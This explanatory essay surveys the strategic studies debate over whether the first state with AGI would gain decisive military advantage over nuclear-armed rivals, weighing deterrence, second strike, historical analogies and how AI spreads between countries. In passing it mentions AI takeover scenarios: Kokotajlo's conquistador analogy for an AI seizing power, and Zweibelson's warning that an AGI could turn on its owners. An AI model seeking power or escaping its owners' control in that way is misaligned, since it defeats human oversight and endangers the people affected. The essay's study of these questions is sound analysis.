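# Would AGI Give Its First Owner Decisive Military Advantage? The Strategic Studies Critique

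## AGI, decisive advantage and nuclear deterrence: the terms of the debate

Some AI forecasters and strategists argue that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a skilled human, would gain overwhelming military superiority over every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. A government that believes this has reason to race for AGI and to fear any rival that is ahead. Between 2023 and 2026, scholars of war and nuclear strategy, along with some former officials, examined the claim and largely rejected it. Their main objection was the threat of nuclear retaliation, but they also pointed out that opponents adapt and that weapons take time to build. Proponents answered that a large enough lead in AI would overcome these obstacles. The disagreement is mostly about substance, but some of it is about vocabulary, because "AGI"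 and "advantage" each have several meanings.

### AGI and superintelligence

AGI usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, with considerable autonomy. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the word in much this way in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But usage varies. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in a Lawfare article, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life.

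In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon deliberately uses "AGI" to cover everything from the language models of that year to superintelligence. People have claimed that each of these will bring a military revolution, and he wants to answer them all. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it is supposed to be something nobody can yet conceive of, and he suggests asking instead what such a system could not do. This is a sensible approach for a rebuttal, but it requires his case to hold across the whole range, and an argument that is sound for a language model of 2025 may fail for a system that outthinks every weapons laboratory in the world.

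The choice of definition also changes the advice people give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

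AGI is not itself a weapon on any of these definitions. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that works through other capabilities. The military case for AGI therefore rests on better plans, faster decisions, or new arms that it helps to invent. Much of the debate concerns the wonder weapon, a new capability that appears suddenly and would by itself decide a conflict. Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate the example of a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that its first attack would leave the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own.

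How suddenly such things could appear depends on the pace of AI progress. An intelligence explosion, or fast takeoff, is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does most AI research. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, as Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Pimpale distinguishes a takeoff lasting hours to weeks, which would leave the leader far ahead of everyone else, from one lasting months to years, during which several projects might advance together.

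As of the end of 2026, AI systems carry out long software tasks with little supervision and have solved major open problems in mathematics. They are less capable in the engineering disciplines that produce missiles and satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) wrote in June that these abilities were much less developed than those in software, though he expects them to follow the same trend.

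### Three levels of military advantage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two tiers of advantage that AI-enabled "superweapons" might confer. The first, subnuclear dominance, is superiority over rivals in everything short of nuclear war, with nuclear deterrence left intact. Their examples of weapons that might provide it include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. The second, which they call a "strategic monopoly", would upset the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. It might come from sensors that make the ocean transparent and expose submarines, a way to pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, or a missile shield that removes the enemy's ability to strike back.

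A strategic monopoly is more commonly called decisive advantage, meaning military superiority so great that no rival, nuclear-armed or not, could resist its holder. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Pimpale, Bostrom meant the ability to set up a permanent world government with a single centre of decision, and so dictate the future. Pimpale finds this too broad to test. He defines decisive advantage instead as the unilateral ability to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. He also requires a plausible political will to use that ability, which Bostrom had treated separately. With this requirement, a weapon that would kill nearly everyone on earth might give decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

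Below both tiers is the ordinary military edge, which can win battles and sometimes wars. Evidence of such an edge is plentiful, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of a larger advantage. Fearon gives the example of drones. Early and skilful use of them helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it disputed with Armenia, and helped Ukraine to hold off Russian advances. But Armenia had no nuclear weapons, and Russia never lost the ability to destroy cities with its own. Even many more cases like these would show only that AI can decide who holds a contested province, not that it could make a nuclear power surrender, because the better-equipped side never had to force such a surrender.

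A critic who shows that nuclear weapons would survive the arrival of AGI has refuted the claim of decisive advantage. But AGI's first owner could still gain subnuclear dominance, and could use it to do great harm to states without nuclear weapons or to the outlying interests of nuclear states.

### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account, as summarised by Lonergan, this requires both a credible threat and a credible assurance, because an opponent that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

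Nuclear weapons made the threat unusually strong, partly because of their explosive power and partly because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945 a state generally had to win that fight before it could inflict the most harm on civilians, a point Fearon also takes from Schelling. A nuclear-armed state that loses on the battlefield still has the power to hurt the winner.

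The threat works only if the weapons survive long enough to be used. A small arsenal in a known place might even invite attack, since the enemy could hope to destroy it in a single strike. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Once two rivals both have it, neither can start a nuclear war without expecting its own destruction. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, and Pimpale dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s.

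Nuclear deterrence also shapes conflicts short of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but Fearon judges that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even without a great-power ally. He compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which size and skill decide, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more about the dispute can therefore outbid one with stronger conventional forces. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the same point about the United States and Russia in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The US economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, but Washington has limited leverage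 over matters that Moscow considers vital. Nuclear states can still coerce or even fight each other, but deterrence limits what one can demand of another.

States protect their second strike by spreading their weapons across different kinds of force. The United States has three, which together make up its nuclear triad:

- Submarines carry ballistic missiles and can stay submerged for months. They are generally the hardest of the three to find, and OpenAI, in a paper on international security, treats their survivability as central to strategic stability for that reason.
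- Land-based missiles sit in hardened silos, whose positions are known but which only a very accurate hit will destroy. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move around and hide.
- Bombers can disperse to other airfields or stay in the air during a crisis.

Not every nuclear power has all of these systems. Britain relies on submarines alone, and the United States has no truck-mounted missiles because, according to Winter-Levy, people would be too alarmed to see nuclear weapons being driven around their cities. The mixture is a form of insurance, since a technique for finding submarines does not help an attacker destroy silos, and an accurate warhead is useless against a target that has moved.

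Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the systems that warn of attack, support the decision to launch and carry the order to the forces. Many nuclear states keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any warhead lands. Such a state's missiles may have left their silos by the time an attacker's arrive.

### Three ways to undo a second strike

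To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, an AI-enabled state would have to take away that power's second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, names three ways to do this.

One way to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent is to destroy the weapons. Strategists call an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear forces before any can be used a splendid first strike. The attacker would need to locate every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment. This is largely a problem of sensor fusion, which means combining data from many kinds of sensor to detect and track a target. Partial success is worth much less because a single submarine, as Winter-Levy notes, may carry as many as 200 warheads. A more modest aim is damage limitation, which means destroying part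 of the rival's force so that its retaliation does less harm.

An attacker could also prevent retaliation by blocking the order to launch. Disabling the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could leave its missiles intact but unused, because the leadership would not know of the attack or could not reach the forces. Killing the leaders who can give the order, which strategists call decapitation, would also block it. A blocked order may get through later, so Fearon argues that the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government.

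The last is to intercept the missiles after launch. The obstacle has historically been the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender has to outspend the attacker ten to one.

An attacker can combine methods. The better its missile defence, the more enemy weapons its first strike can leave intact. Pimpale therefore considers the methods together. His attacker must suppress launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, and stop whatever missiles remain. It must also overcome the taboo that has kept leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945, which is a political condition rather than a technical one. In his earlier essay he mentions other gaps in mutual assured destruction,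 such as shelters that would let a population survive retaliation, or a ruler who does not care what happens to his country.

A countermeasure is any step, technical or not, that reduces the value of an opponent's new capability, such as using decoys, building quieter submarines, changing a routine or adding a second communications line. The period between one side fielding a new capability and the other fielding an adequate countermeasure is a window of vulnerability. Few people in this debate deny that AI could open such windows, but they disagree about how long these windows would last and whether any leader would trust one enough to act on it.

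### The participants

The critics come mostly from political science and defence research. In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND uses theoretical computer science to argue that more data and computing power will not let states reliably find hidden nuclear forces. Lin, who reviewed the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), thought it essential reading. Fearon also argues, from the logic of deterrence, that AGI is unlikely to end any well-prepared state's ability to destroy an attacker's cities. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects real military benefits from AGI but thinks they are easy to overstate, because war is competitive and opponents respond.

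Jon Lindsay, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the most dismissive of the critics. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero and suspects that commercial interests inflate the threat. He therefore partly disputes the premise that AGI will exist, which the other critics mostly grant for the sake of argument. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who are closest to the middle, consider a disarming strike extremely difficult but allow that a fast takeoff could change the calculation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, both at RAND, argue that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is dangerous, and that the United States should make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

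Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the most widely read proponent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They accept that a strategic monopoly is possible but do not recommend racing for one, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and former AI evaluations researcher, makes the most concrete case that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. He argues that it could make the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors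 cheap enough to build by the mid-2030s.

Hardly anyone in this debate is an expert in both AI and nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy remarks that AI specialists understand the technology but not nuclear deterrence, while nuclear specialists are not necessarily up to date with frontier AI. Weisiger says he cannot judge how likely AGI is and discusses only what would follow if it came.

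## The argument that the first state with AGI would dominate

The prediction that AGI's first owner would gain decisive advantage depends on five separate claims. Proponents do not usually list them, but their argument needs them all:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI that no rival shares.
2. Superior intelligence gives that state superior military capability.
3. It builds and fields the new capability before its rivals adapt.
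4. The capability overcomes nuclear deterrence.
5. Military superiority gives the state political control over its rivals.

If each of the five claims independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only about a one-third chance that all of them were. But the claims are not independent. A state with a longer lead has more time to build its weapons, and a state that could disarm its nuclear rivals would find it easier to dictate terms to them. Partial success would also be very valuable. If the leader had the weapons in time but nuclear deterrence survived, it would still have subnuclear dominance.

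Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the argument from proponents' statements and call it the "dominance doctrine". In their version, AI systems take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons that can neutralise its opponents with little effort and stop their AI programmes. They point out that the doctrine also assumes that the owners of a superintelligence could control it. If they could not, the state that built it might not be the one to benefit.

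### Aschenbrenner's case

*Situational Awareness* makes the boldest version of the argument. Aschenbrenner argues that a country could not make up for falling behind in superintelligence with strengths elsewhere, as it can with stealth or hypersonic missiles. A state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human, working day and night. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, the armies of the early 20th century would have gone from horses and trenches to massed tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

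He describes a slower and a faster way this could produce dominance. In the slower one, the leader is one to three years ahead. Robots replace human labour, the economy grows by tens of per cent a year, and factories turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In the faster one, a rapid intelligence explosion makes a lead of a few months decisive, because AI goes from roughly human-level to far superior in that time. The leader would not have time to build a robot economy, so it would rely on weapons that need less industry, such as hacking that shuts down enemy forces, a limited drone swarm that threatens every opposing leader, or an engineered disease. The slower version gives rivals years to respond, while the faster one requires a few new weapons to work almost perfectly with little testing.

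Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would likely extend to destroying a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He adds that entirely new science might offer something even better, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance. He makes this case in one paragraph and does not estimate what any of it would cost or how long it would take to build. Pimpale later tried to supply such estimates.

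Aschenbrenner is less confident about an exclusive lead than his reputation suggests. He argues that China could catch up, because it can build power stations faster than the United States, can probably make adequate chips, and could steal the key algorithms or even a finished model from poorly guarded American laboratories. He therefore wants the US government to secure a large lead, and doubts that there will be one unless the laboratories improve their security. He would like a lead of about two years, partly so that the leader could slow down and make its own systems safe.

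In his account, the United States would gain political control through a bargain. Once it was clearly going to win, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on the technology. He assumes that these governments would recognize that they were losing and agree to negotiate.

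Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow progress, but argues that decisive advantage does not require godlike advances. His record as a forecaster gives this some weight. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, reviews his dated predictions and finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. However, a good record on computing mainly supports the view that powerful AI is coming soon, and is little evidence of whether such AI could find a submarine.

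### How far other writers go

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang support the fourth premise with examples of weapons that might upset the nuclear balance. But because they expect sabotage, they do not assume that any state could keep a large lead undisturbed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that these countries could turn their lead into a "durable advantage", but the passage does not mention nuclear weapons, and a lasting military advantage is not necessarily decisive.

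RAND's researchers treat a decisive first-mover advantage as a risk to plan for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarized for the US Senate a paper he had written a month earlier with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. The sudden emergence of a wonder weapon is the first of his five problems, but he says only that AGI "might" cause it and gives no probability. His example, a cyberattack that prevents a retaliatory cyberattack, would leave the enemy's missiles in place. The consequences he names are a disturbed balance in important regions, the spread of dangerous weapons and a faster race, all of which fall short of decisive advantage. His second problem weakens the case for first-mover dominance,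 since he told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions under which the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage:

- Superintelligence must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could develop their own systems and keep rough parity, or could interfere before the leader was too strong.
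- It must undermine existing deterrents, and in particular a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

The rapid leap supports two of the five premises, since it both preserves the lead and denies rivals the time to adapt. Katzke and Futerman apply their conditions to superintelligence because they think the case for lesser systems is weaker. They note that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, which would not depend on having developed it first. They assume both conditions for the sake of argument, without claiming that either will be met, to show that a race would be dangerous even if the racers were right about the technology. Their paper is therefore a good guide to what proponents have to prove, but it is not evidence that the proponents are right.

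Even the leading laboratories have not settled whether the leap would be abrupt. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes one case in which capabilities improve gently as resources grow and another in which they jump. Only the jump would make a small lead decisive, and the paper does not predict which will happen. To illustrate the stakes, it assumes that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, and the last of the US Navy's twelve new missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

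### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights. He reasons that if superintelligence could produce decades of progress in a few years, a short lead in AI would be just as decisive.

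Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, had offered a different explanation of the 1991 Gulf War in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He asked why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory. Better equipment could not fully explain this. The US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s-design tanks than the US Army lost of its modern ones. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with the modern tank nearly always lost to a well-trained opposing force simulating the Soviet-designed T-72s that Iraq's best divisions used. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons had allowed skilled attackers to punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than older weapons could have.

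Biddle tested this on the Battle of 73 Easting, where a US cavalry regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to enemy fire. The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the piles stopped no shells but were visible for thousands of metres across the flat desert. Their lookouts also failed to warn them, so many crews were probably away from their vehicles when the Americans arrived. Analysts had built a detailed computer simulation of the battle, and Biddle compared runs in which they had corrected these mistakes or removed some of the American technology.

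| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | Simulated US vehicle losses |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Both | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning, but good positions | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions, but good warning | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, but good warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Both | 40 |

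Against a defender who made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite their technology. The attackers' skill mattered too, and losses rose from 2 vehicles to more than 25 when the American formation straggled. Biddle compared new technology to a wedge that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. If he is right, the Gulf War shows what a large technological lead can do against an incompetent opponent, and one should not expect the same result against a competent one.

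Other analysts challenged Biddle, including Daryl Press, who argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough for a rout. Press pointed to a battle at Wadi al-Batin where Iraqi shells had failed to penetrate American tanks even at close range. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Iraqi gunners had hardly hit anything in that battle, yet had still knocked out four of the most modern American tanks. He also said that Press had changed the question from why losses were unprecedentedly low to why the victory was one-sided.

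Biddle showed that a skilled Iraqi army would have inflicted much heavier losses on the coalition, not that it would have won. His findings are therefore compatible with the claim that the technological leader wins. But Aschenbrenner claims that a leader in AGI could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties, and in Biddle's simulations the attacker's low casualties depended on the defender's mistakes.

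Proponents can also fairly reply that AGI might supply skill as well as weapons. Biddle found that the better the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defence has to be, and that correcting only one of the two Iraqi mistakes made almost no difference. Against an AI that planned better than any human staff, a defence that now counts as competent might have as many openings as the Iraqi one did. The technological gap could also be much wider. The simulations removed thermal sights and air supremacy, so they tested a lead of decades at most, and a tank crew's ability to hide from a thermal sight by digging in does not show how a defence would fare against weapons a century ahead. Weisiger answers that no attacker, however intelligent, can reason its way around a well-prepared defence. An AGI might find the route with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. His answer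 is persuasive for armies with roughly today's weapons, but less so for a gap as large as Aschenbrenner imagines, which no war has tested.

The Gulf War does not support the last two premises, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years.

### The conquest of the Aztecs

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a better precedent for political control. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred men, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the only state with superintelligence might overpower its rivals as completely as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs.

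The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Besides Cortés, he discussed Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. In each case, a small force with a modest advantage in technology and strategy gained control over far larger populations. Kokotajlo was writing about an AI that seizes power for itself, but his reasoning would also apply to a state with an AI lead. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

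But Cortés had a great deal of help. Since the 1960s, historians have attributed much of the destruction of the American civilisations to disease, and smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege. Indigenous peoples who wanted to be rid of Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, supplied nearly all of his army. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in an undergraduate history journal, examines the empire as a case of hegemony and defection. Gardiner also warns that Spanish accounts portrayed the native population as childlike and the invasion as a just war, which is a reason to distrust any account that credits the conquest to a few superior Europeans alone.

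A proponent can reply that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, and that recruiting allies was a skill that an AGI might also have. Both points are fair, but Afonso took ports rather than an empire, and Cortés found allies because the Aztecs had already made enemies of their neighbours. A more basic difference is that a nuclear-armed state could respond to an invasion by destroying the invader's cities, while no Aztec ruler could have destroyed Seville.

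### Division among military writers

Some who write for the armed forces accept much of the proponents' case. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026) writes that the first nation to win the AGI race may immediately gain an advantage that no collection of nuclear or conventional weapons could deter, leaving its rivals no way to regain parity. He thinks a lead of three to six months might be too short, but one or two years would probably be enough.

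Zweibelson's most original suggestion is that an AGI could get around nuclear deterrence without finding any weapons. In what he calls "phantasmal war", an AGI would attack a society's shared sense of reality with convincing fabrications, financial collapse and untraceable cyberattacks. Soldiers would never leave their barracks, and the losing side might not realise it had lost. If this worked, a government might never order retaliation. But he does not explain how an attacker could be sure of confusing a nuclear command in time, and a leadership that no longer knew what was real might be more likely to launch its missiles. He also warns repeatedly that an AGI could turn on its owners, and in the fictional scenario that opens his article, American and Chinese systems destroy each other and set humanity back to the 17th century.

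In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that any military that keeps humans involved in controlling its operations will lose. He cites the American campaign against Iran, in which AI tools helped to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. He foresees a war in which AGI directs thousands of drone swarms at once and rewrites its own methods as it fights, so that it may be ten times better by the end of the first day.

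This strongly supports the idea that superior intelligence brings superior military capability. Lacey offers much less support for the other premises. He imagines both sides having AGI, so neither has an exclusive lead, and he does not argue that AGI would defeat a nuclear deterrent. He even allows that the loser of the opening battle might refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either had won. Human soldiers would then have to fight on the ground, with help from AGI.

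Other defence specialists expect less of the first mover. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point grants that superintelligence might produce a wonder weapon, but argues that a decisive lead in hiding or finding nuclear forces may not last, because each side's advances provoke a response. It also doubts that a government would know when a rival had developed superintelligence. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles, but a new AI system would leave no such trace. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

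## Whether one state's lead in AI would be large, exclusive and lasting

The case for decisive advantage assumes that one state has much better AI than anyone else and keeps it to itself long enough to use it. This assumption is open to doubt because AI has so far spread between countries within months.

### The symmetric-access critique

According to the symmetric-access critique, rivals of the first state with AGI will soon have comparable AI. The critique holds that this AI will help hiders as well as finders, and defenders as well as attackers, so the military advantages will largely cancel out. For example, an AI that can detect a submarine's trace in noisy sensor data might also help the submarine's owner make that trace fainter.

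In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that if AGI brings a leap in the ability to break into networks, it should also bring a leap in the ability to find and fix their vulnerabilities, so the net effect on cyberwar is unclear when both sides have it. He guesses that AGI on both sides would favour the defence in land war, because it would make weapons more accurate and attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

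But equal access to AI would not necessarily keep attack and defence in balance. If AI made submarines easy to find, two states with equally good AI could each find the other's submarines, and each would have a reason to strike first.

The critique has two versions, which need different evidence. In the parity version, rivals reach the leader's level so soon that the leader has no time to exploit its position. This depends on how fast AI spreads. In the good-enough version, rivals may stay behind, but a somewhat weaker AI is enough to protect their forces, because hiding a missile launcher may take less intelligence than finding one. This version could survive a lasting gap, provided that the gap was not too wide. (Critics also point to countermeasures that need no advanced AI at all, such as decoys.)

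### How AI spreads

AI reaches other countries mainly through open publication, distillation, theft and independent discovery.

Even a government with no leading AI company of its own can have capable AI, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power can then run those models. Paul Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best of these open-weight models were three months behind the best models of any kind. Many open-weight models are Chinese. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them.

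Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

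In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and called this the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies described proxy networks that got around geographic restrictions, premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and attempts to extract the models' reasoning as well as their answers. They concluded that distillation had made the companies' model development much faster and cheaper. Anthropic had already reported in February that three of the companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry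 called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The more China's progress depends on distillation, the more it needs continued access to American models, and the more American companies could widen their lead by keeping their best models to themselves.

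Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice.

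Stealing a model could help a rival more than imitating it, because the thief gets the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think that reaching four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. A competitor that could keep stealing models might never fall far behind, if it had the skill to run and improve them. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might help the companies defend themselves.

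Rivals can also make the same discoveries on their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than advancing the frontier. Mueller, of RAND, suggests that China's leaders might be content to be a "fast follower" and let the Americans make the breakthroughs first.

### The size of China's lag

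Scharre wrote in June 2026 that Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones, which he called essentially technological parity. The Cipher Brief article puts the gap at two to three months and says people had once assumed it was a year or more, but gives no source for these figures. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones.

These estimates may understate the American lead because they compare publicly available models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Scharre notes that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed the release of some models for fear of cyberattacks. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the most advanced cyber abilities of April 2026 would be openly available within 12 to 18 months, which is several times the three-month lag of open-weight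 models. A government seeking a military advantage from AI would presumably use the best model in the country, released or not.

The estimates also leave out how much computing power each side has. If two states have the same model, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age and considers it the main advantage that the United States can still protect. US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, although the Trump administration approved the sale of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026. It announced further restrictions in November. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. Theft and distillation would then narrow the gap in model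 quality but not in the number of copies each state can run.

### Scharre's case that AI levels the field

Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future*, in Foreign Affairs, directly challenges the idea that AI will extend American military superiority. The United States kept a long lead in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but Scharre thinks it has no discernible advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. Drones are cheap and use widely available technology. Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is acquiring only 50,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States controlled the skies, but Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed a $300 million early-warning aircraft, leaving the United States with only 15 of that type.

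Scharre argues that AI will spread in the same way because it comes from commercial companies. US forces used large language models to set priorities among targets in Iran, probably the first significant use of such models in battle. Scharre expected China's military to have equally capable models within a few months, and every other military and armed group to get such tools eventually. He therefore thinks that adopting AI well matters more than inventing it. Britain innovated first with aircraft carriers, but had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War. He also cites Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the average gap between the two sides' technology was less than three years.

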